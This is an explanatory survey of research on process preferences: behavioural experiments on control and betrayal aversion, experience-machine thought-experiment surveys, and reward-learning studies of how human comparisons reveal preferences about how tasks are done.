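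When the difference in pay was $1, 64 percent chose the manager who allowed free choice. At $2 the share fell to 36 percent, and at $8 it was 7 percent. Students were also less willing to pay for free choice when doing so meant a larger loss. The experimenters had told them that $5 was typical, and counted anything less as a loss. Over pay differences of $1 to $4, students chose freedom 38 percent of the time when both offers were above $5, and 30 percent when both were below it.

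These figures probably overstate the value of choice itself. The controlling manager told students who disobeyed, "Always do as I say", and they rated him as far less fair and accepting, so some may have paid to avoid how he treated them. Free choice had also earned students more earlier in the game, because those who could choose learned to pick the best deck, which paid $8.47 on average. The controlling manager spread his orders evenly over four decks that averaged about $4.17. The job offers fixed the pay in advance, but students could easily still have felt that the other manager was better for them.

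In most of these experiments, deciding took very little effort. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) offered people a menu of investments and asked whether they wanted to choose or let someone else do it. People who had to consider their choice were more willing to hand it over, even if they were experienced decision-makers. A premium measured on a choice that takes a few seconds may therefore be a poor guide to whether someone wants to compare forty pension funds.

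### Trust, betrayal and fair rules

When people can't decide an outcome themselves, they may also care whether another person or chance decides it. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser tested this in *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (2004). A participant could take a sure $10, or trust a stranger who would either share fairly, leaving her with $15, or exploit her, leaving her with $8. She stated the lowest probability of fair sharing at which she would take the risk. In a second version the payoffs were the same, but chance decided whether she got $15 or $8.

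If p is the chance of the good result, trusting pays 8 + 7p dollars on average, which equals the sure $10 when p is about 29 percent. On average, people required a 32 percent chance of the good result when chance decided and 54 percent when the stranger did. The extra 22 points are worth about $1.54 in expected earnings. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the difference to betrayal aversion, a dislike of being let down by a person, beyond the loss itself.

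Some participants may have misunderstood the question, though. Asked for the lowest acceptable chance that a stranger will be fair, someone might instead say how often she thinks people ought to be fair, or how often she expects them to be. Neither reading makes much sense when chance decides, so the misunderstanding would raise only the answer about the stranger.

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, could also contribute to the difference. *What you don't know won't hurt you* describes a laboratory experiment designed to rule it out. The experiment kept the probability of betrayal the same and varied whether people could find out that someone had betrayed them. People invested about a third less when they could find out.

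This is good evidence that betrayal hurts, but it makes the preference harder to classify. Someone who cared about not being betrayed would gain nothing from ignorance, because the betrayal would happen anyway. People who invest more when they can't find out whether they were betrayed seem to be avoiding a painful discovery. They would experience that discovery afterwards, so it could count as part of the outcome.

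Participants can also have preferences between sets of rules. Anger at a low offer often depends on whether the proposer could have offered more, so an apparent dislike of a procedure may be a response to someone's intentions. In *Purely Procedural Preferences*, Nadine Chlass, Werner Güth and Topi Miettinen designed ways of dividing money that gave the same expected payoffs or revealed the same information about the other player's intentions, but differed in other respects. Participants still preferred some procedures to others, and their preferences were related to how they reasoned about moral questions, which confusion would not obviously explain.

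### Doing nothing

Other preferences about procedures are harder to defend. *Process Utility and the Effect of Inaction Frames* (2018) studied choices between two options, one of which most people preferred, and made one of them the result of doing nothing. Fewer people ended up with the popular option when it was the default, while more people ended up with the unpopular option when it was the default. If people were simply drawn to the default, both options would have gained. The paper attributes the effects to "process utility", the value people get from how they obtain something.

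Suppose that 80 percent of people choose coffee over tea when they have to press a button for either. Now coffee arrives unless they press a button for tea. If one person in five cares more about pressing or not pressing than about the drink, and these people divide equally, then coffee's share is

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%

If tea is the drink that arrives when people do nothing, the same sum raises its share from 20 to 26 percent. Both changes are in the direction the experiments found. But the numbers would be the same if the new arrangement confused one person in five, who then pressed or waited at random. Random responses can shrink a majority but can't turn it into a minority, so a reversal would be better evidence of a real preference.

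Even a real preference of this kind would be hard to interpret. Some people want to have actively chosen a thing, an understandable reason for pressing the button. Others may want to avoid responsibility for the result, like Norma, who wished that someone else would divide the money. A learner given only the record of who pressed the button couldn't distinguish these people from those who hadn't read the instructions.

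### A longer pain with a better ending

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked 32 men to hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14°C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds, then added 30 more while the water gradually warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

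The usual explanation is that people remember an episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 for the first minute of both trials, and in the long trial it then falls steadily to 6 over another 30 seconds. The average of the worst moment and the end is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so people would remember the long trial as milder. But the total pain, added up second by second, is 480 for the short trial and 690 for the long one.

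The men seem to have chosen the long trial because they remembered it as less painful, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more. Their choice looks like a process preference because it depends on the order of the sensations. But it differs from reasonable preferences about order, such as that of a hiker who may want the steepest climb first so that she can enjoy the walk down. Kahneman later argued that the men would have chosen differently if the experimenters had described the options as a 90-second immersion or only its first 60 seconds. A system that took their choice at face value would conclude that they wanted the extra half-minute of cold water.

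### How the findings compare

More information should weaken some of these preferences but not others. An accurate description would probably remove most of the preference for the longer cold-water trial. Participants in the quiz experiment gave up money to bet on themselves even with their own estimates on the screen. The preference for choosing between lotteries was no weaker among the people whose answers were most consistent. Information had the opposite effect in the betrayal test, where people became more cautious when they could learn the truth.

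People could also give reasons for some of these preferences that they would probably stand by after the experiment was explained to them. Learning that the payoffs are equal doesn't refute "I would rather depend on myself" or "I don't want a stranger deciding for me", because neither is a claim about payoffs. But "The second trial hurt less" is a claim about the experience, and it is false if it refers to the total amount of pain.

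The premiums for control are smaller in the simpler experiments. They were about 17 percent for authority over a project, 8 to 15 percent for betting on oneself and 5 percent for choosing between lotteries. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because each experiment calculates them from a different base amount. Freundt and colleagues think their figure is lower because their test isolates a single motive, and people do have more to care about in a project than in a choice between two lotteries. But people can also misunderstand a complicated task more easily, and the results for pairs who discussed the delegation game suggest that confusion could explain some of the difference.

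People also differ in ways an average doesn't show. In Freundt and colleagues' main experiment, those who wanted to choose would pay 184 points on average to do so, and those who didn't would pay 119 to avoid it. If those prices measure what each procedure is worth, letting everyone choose is worth 67 points more per person than having someone else choose for everyone, and giving each person the procedure they prefer is worth about 99 more. The prices come from people who had been offered the chance to delegate, so by Bernheim and colleagues' proof they may not show how well off the same people would be without that offer. Still, a system that learned only the average would make everyone choose, including the quarter of people who would pay not to.

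## Thought-experiment surveys: the experience machine

Laboratory experiments usually put a few dollars at stake. Nobody can run one in which people give up their real lives, so philosophers describe such choices and ask people to imagine making them. The best-known case is Nozick's experience machine, from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*.

### The scenario and the argument

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines that neuropsychologists can give a person any experience she wants by stimulating her brain. She would think and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend, while in fact she floated in a tank with electrodes attached. If she ran out of ideas, she could pick from experiences that companies had collected from other people's lives. Every two years she would come out to choose more. Nozick asks whether she should plug in for life, and he expects most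 people to say no.

In a 1989 version, Nozick removed several reasons for refusing that were unrelated to whether the experiences were real. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy supply the machines. Everyone else can have one too, so nobody needs the person choosing to stay behind and help. She enters the machine for the rest of her life and forgets having entered it.

Many philosophers have used the expected refusals against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. The argument has four steps:

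1. If hedonism were true, life in the machine would be better for a person than her real life.
2. Most people judge that it would not be.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation for that is that reality really is good for people, so hedonism is false.

The last step can't be a simple deduction. Most people also value wealth, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, it doesn't follow that people who don't value it are wrong. Preference learning doesn't need this step, because it depends only on whether people want to live in reality for its own sake and how strongly they want it. Surveys can help answer both questions.

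The experience machine is relevant to process preferences because it gives people the feeling of achieving something without the achievement. If we treat felt experience as the outcome, the machine improves the outcome, but the person no longer does the things she experiences doing. Someone who understands the offer and refuses it cares more about actually doing those things than about the extra pleasure, while someone who accepts may still care about doing them, but less than about the pleasure.

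The machine also takes away the results, since there is no novel for anyone to read. Someone who refuses because she wants the novel to exist has an ordinary preference about outcomes. Nozick also imagined a result machine, which would bring about in the world whatever a person would have brought about herself. Refusing the result machine would reveal a process preference in the strict sense, because she would want to write the novel herself even though it would exist either way. Later surveys asked about the experience machine, so their findings mix the two kinds of preference.

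### Who would plug in

Nozick offered no data, but Weijers (2014) collected some in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* by giving forms to four classes of first-year marketing and philosophy students. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84 percent) chose reality.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. Another tenth called it scary or unnatural, which Weijers counted as overactive imagination. That seems harsh, since the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. Even if we drop both groups, about 37 refusals remain against 13 acceptances. But this doesn't remove all the distortion, because a student who was simply frightened may have given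 a more respectable reason.

Philosophers don't keep to the terms any better than laypeople. Among those who chose reality in Löhr (2018), 46 percent of philosophers and 39 percent of laypeople had resisted or embellished the story in one of these ways. One philosopher refused to plug in because of a husband and son, although Nozick had told readers not to worry about people who might need them. Philosophers also answered different versions of the scenario inconsistently, though slightly less so than other people.

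### Starting inside the machine

In 1994, the legal scholar Adam Kolber suggested reversing the question and asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, put this to undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. They imagined a stranger coming to the door, explaining that their whole life had been a computer program, and asking whether they wanted to be unplugged. Groups of 24 were told different things about the real life that awaited them. The first three rows below show results reported by the Chronicle of Higher Education, and the last shows the follow-up, which Weijers discusses.

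| What students heard about their real life | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| It is not at all like their life so far | 41% |

The students who heard nothing about their real life are a better comparison for the 84 percent who refused Nozick's offer. People often use the 13 percent, or 3 students out of 24, but that comparison is unfair because a prison is a bad place to live whether or not one values reality.

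The Monaco result is more useful. If people wanted only pleasure and contact with reality, nearly everyone should have chosen to leave for Monaco, which offered both, but half chose to stay. De Brigard concluded that people are averse to abandoning the life they have had, whether it is virtual or real. If so, refusing Nozick's machine is not evidence that they value reality. But with only 24 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval around that 50 percent runs from about 30 to 70 percent.

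De Brigard's conclusion also goes further than his data. Suppose there are three types of people. Realists choose reality wherever they start, pleasure-seekers choose the machine wherever they start, and stayers remain where they are. Realists and stayers both refuse Nozick's offer, so they make up 84 percent, and the other 16 percent are pleasure-seekers. Only realists leave De Brigard's machine, so if 54 percent leave, 54 percent are realists and 30 percent are stayers. If we use the follow-up's figure of 41 percent instead, 41 percent are realists and 43 percent are stayers. On either figure, the starting point changes many people's answers, but realists still outnumber pleasure-seekers by more than two to one.

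These proportions are only illustrative. The two samples came from different countries, and the choices are not exact opposites. Nozick's machine offers far more pleasure than ordinary life, while De Brigard's continued the life that students already had. Some of them may have chosen to leave because they were curious or hoped that reality would be more fun. But the example shows why a large shift between two scenarios can't establish that the preference for reality is only bias.

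### Advice for Boris

Reversing the scenario makes the machine the status quo, so it doesn't remove status quo bias. Weijers therefore wrote a version with no status quo. Students advised a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose the machine or reality for good, and will then forget that he chose.

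About 55 percent of the students said that Boris should choose the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports 82 students, but Weijers reports 77, which must be right because 42 out of 77 is 54.5 percent and no whole number out of 82 gives that percentage. With 77 students, the 95 percent interval is about 43 to 66 percent, so the vote was effectively a tie. Weijers therefore says that this scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories such as hedonism.

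Support for the machine was about 40 points higher than in Nozick's version, and *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) divides this rise into three steps. Rewriting the story to remove distractions added 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and making the starting point neutral added another 12. Only the last step isolates the effect of the status quo, and it accounts for less than a third of the rise. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce bias, but it could suppress a real value, because someone who would give up a great deal of pleasure to live in reality might hesitate to demand the same of someone else.

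An earlier run in 2011 bears more directly on whether people care about doing things themselves. In that version, people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions". In the later one, they only felt as if they did, and the story added that they didn't really do these things. Support for the machine was 60 percent (75 of 124) in the earlier version and 55 percent in the later one. This fits the idea that people value making their own decisions, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

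Boris would also be much happier in the machine, so the students had to weigh reality against pleasure. Stevenson (2018) argues in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that answers to such scenarios are generally calculations about trade-offs, not judgments about what has value. Rowland makes a similar point with De Brigard's data. Far more students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco, as one would expect if they valued both reality and pleasure but gave pleasure more weight. A student who sent Boris to the machine might well have thought that Boris was giving up something worth having.

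### A pill instead of a machine

In a survey by Hindriks and Douven (2018), 29 percent of respondents accepted a short version of Nozick's machine, but 53 percent accepted a pill that would give them pleasant experiences.

A pill is more familiar than a tank with electrodes, which probably explains some of the increase. But the pill also takes away much less. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it changes how people feel without changing their perception of the world. A novelist on the pill still writes her own book and sees her own friends, but enjoys it all more than the facts would warrant. If people refuse the machine because they want to do things, not merely feel as if they were doing them, they should object less to the pill, and they do. The survey can't separate this explanation from the pill's familiarity. Another survey could try to do so by describing a pill that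 leaves people unconscious and dreaming, which would be just as familiar but would cut them off from the world.

Nearly half of the respondents still refused the pill. Some may have disliked the idea of drugs, and others may have wanted their feelings to fit what was happening to them.

### Two equally happy lives

Rowland removed the trade-off by stipulating that Boris will be equally happy and live equally long whether he chooses the machine or reality. In this version, Boris has had half of his most enjoyable experiences in each. Of 81 people on Mechanical Turk, 73 (90 percent) said that the real life would be best for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

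This is the closest of the surveys to the cook's choice between two identical stews, and the preference for reality is overwhelming. However, people could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist would want to give. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this mistake severely undermines the study. Stevenson has a similar worry about the earlier surveys, which also offered only two answers.

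Rowland replies that people who saw no difference would have ticked the two boxes about equally often. If all eight votes for the machine came from such people, we would expect about eight of the 73 votes for reality to have come from them too, which would leave 65 of the 81 participants with a real preference for reality. Participants also had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. This mostly answers the objection, although indifferent people might not pick at random if one answer sounds more respectable.

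A harder problem is that Boris loses nothing by choosing reality. Suppose someone judging his case is 99 percent sure that only pleasure matters, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that reality would add 10 units to Boris's well-being. Choosing reality then gives Boris an expected gain of 0.1 units with no risk of loss, so that person should pick it for him despite being nearly certain that hedonism is true. Philosophers call this the freebie problem. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) discuss it in *Freebie Problem* in connection with a similar argument by the philosopher Eden Lin, who compares two lives that feel exactly the same.

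The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have another doubt about such comparisons. A real life usually does some good in the world, unlike a simulated one, so people may prefer the real life on moral grounds and mistake that preference for a judgment about what is best for the person living it. Rowland asked participants to ignore the effects on everyone else, but the philosopher with the husband and son shows that such instructions don't always work.

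Rowland's result is therefore good evidence that most people prefer reality when choosing it means no loss of happiness, but very weak evidence about how much happiness they would give up for it. The two Boris surveys are more informative together: about 90 percent of people chose reality for him when the lives were equally happy, and about 45 percent did when the machine was far more enjoyable. If the students and the online participants were alike, roughly 45 percent of people value reality but would trade it for enough pleasure. A system that had learned only from Rowland's question might refuse that trade however much pleasure it offered, and one that had learned only from the students' answers could easily overlook that the small majority who were willing to give up reality may still have valued it.

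### Bias or attachment?

Status quo bias exists outside philosophy. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021) repeated four scenarios from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's 1988 paper, which first demonstrated the bias experimentally, in two experiments with just over 300 Americans each. People favoured the existing option when they divided a budget, invested money or chose between college jobs, but showed no substantial bias when they chose the colour of a car. We therefore can't assume that the bias affects every choice with an existing option, and the only way to find out is to change which option is the existing one and see whether people choose differently.

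Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes a field study of electricity customers. Some had a reliable but expensive supply, and others had a cheaper one that failed more often. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of each group preferred the one they already had, and only 6 percent wanted what the other group had. Weijers accepts that status quo bias is not the only possible explanation, and customers may have had reasons to want the service they had.

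The same difficulty arises with the experience machine. Wanting things to stay the same is a bias only if it is inappropriate, and people can have good reasons to keep a life they know. Anyone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everyone she took to be a friend or relative. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that it is reasonable to want to keep such relationships. When he told people that they would have to start again in reality, 71 percent chose to stay in the machine. In the most similar of De Brigard's versions, which put less emphasis on starting again, 59 percent did. Smith's participants came from two countries and many walks of life, so De Brigard's result was probably not limited to students.

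Weijers concedes that the loss of relationships may have made status quo bias look considerably stronger in De Brigard's study than it was, but thinks that some bias would remain. Smith also complained that De Brigard used small groups and said too little about how he ran the study. More fundamentally, he doubted that anyone filling in a form could adopt the state of mind of a person who really faced the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who are not facing it will be calmer and so probably more rational. That is a fair answer for a philosopher who wants considered judgments, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to predict what people would do if the machine existed.

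Weijers later measured how much relationships matter. He asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine with vastly more enjoyable experiences, no health problems and simulated, improved versions of their favourite people. Forty-two percent said they should. Another 101 people read the same story with the added detail that all their family and friends had already gone into their own machines and would be permanently out of contact. Of this group, 68 percent said they should accept.

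In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) concludes that people matter to us more than reality does, and that we don't want to lose the experience of continuing our relationships. But the first machine already provided that experience, and 58 percent refused it. Someone who cared only about how life felt would have accepted both offers, because both machines gave her much more pleasure and, as far as she could tell, the company of her friends. The people the extra sentence would sway seem to want their actual friends rather than convincing copies. That is a preference for contact with reality, though a more specific one than Nozick had in mind.

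The other 32 percent stayed out of the machine even when reality no longer contained anyone they loved. Weijers points out that some of them may have been attached to real places or to the prospect of meeting new, real people. Some may also have distrusted the machine.

Small changes in wording or sample clearly affect the results a lot. Weijers regards the first story as a clean version of Nozick's, yet 42 percent accepted it, compared with 16 percent of students who accepted the original. No single percentage from these surveys can therefore be treated as the share of people who value reality. Acceptance was also more common among people who were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed in the past week. Weijers warns that he tested many variables without correcting for this, so these patterns may be due to chance. The link with depression would still make sense as a trade-off,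 because the machine offers more to a person whose real life is unhappy.

De Brigard maintains his earlier view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adding risk aversion to status quo bias as a reason why people refuse the machine. The chapter also cites users of the virtual world Second Life, who find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. But these users meet and talk to real people there, which weakens the example. Someone could spend every evening in Second Life and still refuse a machine in which she would be alone.

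### Choosing for someone who will never know

All of these surveys asked about hypothetical choices. Real choices are harder to study, because a person who chooses between a truth and an illusion will know which one she got. The economists Gonzalo Arrieta and Lukas Bolte solved this problem by having people choose for somebody else.

In a design that Arrieta and Bolte (2023) registered as *Red or Blue Pill?*, participants decide whether a man called Alex will receive two economics books with handwritten notes to him from their authors or the same books with fake notes. Alex prefers the real notes, but neither he nor anyone else could tell them from the fakes. Participants choose how much of a surprise bonus he should lose to get the real ones. They answer once assuming he will learn which books he received and once assuming he won't. The two sets of books differ only in how the notes were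 produced, so Alex's preference is a process preference, although a modest one compared with wanting to live a real life.

If a participant would take $5 from Alex's bonus to get him the real notes, whether or not he will find out, she is treating his welfare as independent of his beliefs. If she would take $5 when he will find out and nothing when he won't, she is treating his welfare as depending only on his beliefs. If she would take $5 when he will find out and $2 when he won't, she is giving weight both to what he believes and to whether the notes are real.

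The results resemble the third pattern on average, but people disagree widely. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino reports that 42 percent of participants saw welfare as independent of beliefs, 22 percent saw it as wholly dependent on them, and 29 percent cared about both beliefs and reality. The average participant also valued accurate beliefs. Status quo bias is an unlikely explanation, because Alex owns neither set of books when the participants choose. The participants also don't have to imagine tanks, electrodes or losing everyone they know.

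Participants may have had other motives, though. They knew Alex preferred the real notes, and some may have honoured his wish out of respect without believing it made his life better. Choosing for others can also differ from choosing for oneself, as it did for Norma, who shared her money only when the decision was hers. But if we take the answers at face value, 71 percent of participants thought Alex's welfare depended at least partly on something he would never find out. Alex would rate his books the same whether the notes were real or fake.

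## Reward-learning experiments: what human raters' comparisons convey

People who compare the behaviour of AI systems seldom say how they want a task done. The preferences a program infers from their choices depend on what it assumes they were judging.

### Judging a delivery van

Knox and colleagues compared two such assumptions using a game in which a van makes a delivery on a 100-square grid. A move costs $1 on white road and $2 on brick. Coins add $1 and roadblocks cost $1. The game ends when the van reaches its destination, which earns $50, or hits a sheep, which costs $50. Raters on Mechanical Turk learned these amounts and practised driving the van, then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short drives each. Removing raters who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

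The usual assumption is that people prefer the drive with the higher partial return, meaning the reward collected during the drive itself. Knox and colleagues proposed instead that people prefer the drive with less regret, a measure of how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best ones. If nothing in the game depends on chance,

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

where V is the most that the van could still earn from a given square.

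Suppose the van is five moves along white road from its destination. The first four moves cost $1 each and the last earns $50, so V is 46. One driver goes two squares towards the destination, and another two squares away.

| | Towards | Away |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| V at the end of the drive | 48 | 44 |
| Regret | 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0 | 46 − (−2 + 44) = 4 |

The logistic formula predicts an even split if people judge by partial return, but a 98 percent preference for the drive towards the destination if they judge by regret. The two assumptions can also favour opposite drives. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because it has not yet lost anything, but judging by regret favours the second.

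Regret fitted the raters' choices better than partial return did, though neither model predicts individual answers well. The average penalty for a wrong prediction, calculated from the logarithm as before, was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These penalties mean that the regret model gave the raters' actual choices a probability of about 57 percent, and the partial return model about 54 percent.

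Regret also led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did when the reward was learned from sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons. With 180 or more, both always succeeded.

One reason to expect such an advantage is that reward functions with different best plans can predict the same choices under partial return. Adding $2 to the reward for every move would raise the partial returns of two drives of equal length by the same amount, so the predicted choice between them would not change. But moves on white road would now earn $1 instead of costing $1, so the best plan would be to avoid the destination and drive around forever, and the regrets would change as a result.

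### Good decisions and good results

The raters had learned what every event was worth and that the aim was to make money. Someone who cares only about money has good reason to prefer a van that is heading for the $50, so the raters' comparisons don't show that they valued good decisions for their own sake.

The formula also rules out a process preference in the strict sense. Two drives that start on the same square, earn the same amount and end on the same square have the same regret. Even if a rater prefers the one of two such drives that passes the park, the regret model predicts that the rater is equally likely to choose either, as does the partial return model. The result shows that people look ahead when they give feedback, but it doesn't show which routes they like.

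When chance is involved, a bad decision can lead to a good result. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) added tunnels to the game that send the van to a random tunnel elsewhere without a penalty. Suppose a van is three moves from its destination, where V is 48, and the tunnel is equally likely to leave it one move away (V = 50) or eleven moves away (V = 40). Entering the tunnel is worth 45 on average, so the decision has a regret of 3 wherever the van comes out. But the driver's prospects improve by 2 if the van comes out near the destination. A careful driver who moves one square closer has no regret and no change in prospects. A rater should therefore prefer the careful driver if they judge decisions, but the lucky driver if they judge results.

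Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used this game to test whether the question's wording affects the answers, with ten people per group. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" This was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it moved answers significantly towards regret. In the game without tunnels, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect.

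Training had a larger effect. Ten people learned to calculate partial return and ten others learned to calculate regret, and each group's answers moved clearly towards the measure it had learned. In a different game, the people trained on partial return still used it more than others did. But the regret model fitted untrained people in that game better than the partial return model fitted those trained to use partial return. People therefore seem to judge by regret naturally, at least when they know the rewards.

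These experiments suggest that raters' comparisons, like answers to a survey, depend partly on the question asked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people changed their judgments when they believed their answers would train a system. They propose asking about results and decisions separately. Answers about results would show that winning a lottery is better than losing, and answers about decisions would show that buying a ticket was unwise. If someone cares about how an assistant behaves as well as what it achieves, asking her about each separately would probably work better than asking which of two recordings she prefers.

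Other studies come closer to capturing process preferences. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared simulated robot movements, each shown with its total reward. In one type of comparison, most chose the movement with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. They may have disliked clumsiness itself, or taken it as a sign that the robot would fail later. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people compared robot paths, answering six questions per task, and the preferred path across a table avoided passing over electronics. The program could learn this preference because one of its features counted how often a path passed over them. But most people who prefer such a path presumably want to avoid damaging the electronics, which is a preference about outcomes.

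### When a means becomes an end

A program that wrongly assumes people don't look ahead can mistake an instrumental process preference for an intrinsic one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that this mistake can have severe consequences.

Their example has three states, which could describe a musician's days. An ordinary day is worth 0 to her, a rehearsal −1 and a concert 25. On each ordinary day, she has a one-in-ten chance of getting a rehearsal room for the next day. After a rehearsal she can give a concert or rehearse again, and after a concert she returns to ordinary days. Her best plan is to give a concert after every rehearsal. A full cycle then takes 12 days on average and is worth 24, or 2 a day.

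She doesn't enjoy rehearsals, but she would choose one over an ordinary day because it brings the next concert closer. It saves her an average wait of ten days, each worth 2, so being at a rehearsal is worth 20 more to her than being at an ordinary day. If a program infers rewards from such choices and assumes that she considers only the day itself, it will learn the following:

| | What the day is worth to her | Reward the program learns |
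|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0 | 0 |
| Rehearsal | −1 | 20 |
| Concert | 25 | 23 |

Under the learned reward, rehearsing every day scores 20 a day, while her own plan scores about 3.6. An assistant that maximised this reward would book rehearsals forever, which is the worst possible schedule for her.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and choices between single steps from the same starting point. When the choices are between longer stretches, the program learns a mixture of each day's own value and the value of what it leads to. But Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture can produce the same failure if the goal is valuable enough and rarely available. They used no raters, and they expect their definition of such a mixture to be too strict for real cases. Still, the van experiment suggests that people choose in the way the theorem requires.

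A program could account for people looking ahead, but it would need a model of what they expect. The regret model assumes they can recognise the best decisions. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that raters may not know what the best policy is. They assume instead that raters estimate how well the policy they are watching would do if it continued. If so, the same stretch of driving could get different ratings depending on who the rater thinks is at the wheel. Their experiments test a training method based on this assumption, using simulated robots and a language model.

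Raters of language models mostly compare single responses, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between the models of preference largely disappear in that case. The differences matter again when people judge unfinished work. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an incomplete chain of reasoning by where it is likely to lead. A rater who prefers a solution that checks each step may therefore value the checking itself, or may just expect it to lead to the right answer.

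### Learning rewards that depend on history

A program needs some memory, such as a reward machine, to learn that a robot may throw out papers only after asking. A designer normally has to choose the events that the reward machine responds to, but Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) show in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* how a program can learn both the events and the machine from behaviour.

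Suppose a well-behaved robot asks its owner for permission by going to her study, and she always says yes. If it comes to the desk from the study, it throws out the papers. If it comes from the hall, it leaves them alone. The method works as follows:

1. Find pairs of histories after which the robot behaves differently in the same place. Here, "study, then desk" and "hall, then desk" form such a pair.
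2. Require the machine to be in different internal states after the two histories, since nothing else could explain the difference.
3. Use a logic solver to find a label for each place, and rules for moving between internal states, that keep every such pair apart.
4. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find rewards for the resulting machine.

The program needs only two internal states here, one for having visited the study and one for not having visited it, and nobody has to tell it that the study matters.

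Shehab and colleagues also prove that histories are long enough if their number of steps equals the number of places times the square of the largest number of internal states allowed. That is 12 steps for three places and two internal states, but 2,500 for 100 places and five internal states. This is why, in the active version of their method, they request extensions of particular histories instead of collecting them all.

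The method learns from a robot's policy rather than from ratings, and it assumes the policy is the best one for some reward, apart from a fixed amount of randomness. If a superstitious person threw out papers only after touching wood, the method would treat touching wood the same way as permission. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises here too, and a better memory doesn't solve it.

Rating whole episodes is another way to take history into account. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that receives one score at the end of each episode, for instance from 0 to 4. An owner could give a 4 for "asked, then threw" and a 0 for "threw without asking". The program still needs a list of features that describes the whole episode, including whether the robot asked. The best policy may depend on history,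 but Elahi and colleagues restrict their practical search to policies that don't, to keep the calculation manageable. A robot with such a policy could get a low score for not asking, even though it can't base its actions on whether it has already asked.

If the owner can already state her rule, a program can generate the comparisons. In *RLAF*, Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) use an automaton to rank trajectories by how many steps of a task the system completed in the right order and how close it came to completing the next one. The program then learns a reward from these rankings, so nobody has to decide how many points each step is worth. This method can enforce a known process preference but can't discover an unknown one.

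All three methods have been tested only in simulation, mostly in small grid worlds. We don't yet know whether real people's ratings are consistent enough to reveal a rule like "ask first".

### What raters and programs cannot see

A robot may also have to guess whether the owner gave permission. Suppose throwing out the papers is worth 5 with permission and −10 without it, and the robot heard something that sounded like "yes". If there is an 80 percent chance that she agreed, throwing them out is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. If the chance is 50 percent, it is worth −2.5. A reward model whose only input is the present view must give both cases the same score.

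*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies programs that use the history to estimate such probabilities and then learn rewards from comparisons. Its upper limit on the error in the learned reward has several parts. One shrinks as people provide more comparisons. Another comes from the program's mistaken model of the world, such as an overestimate of how well its microphone works, and more comparisons don't remove it.

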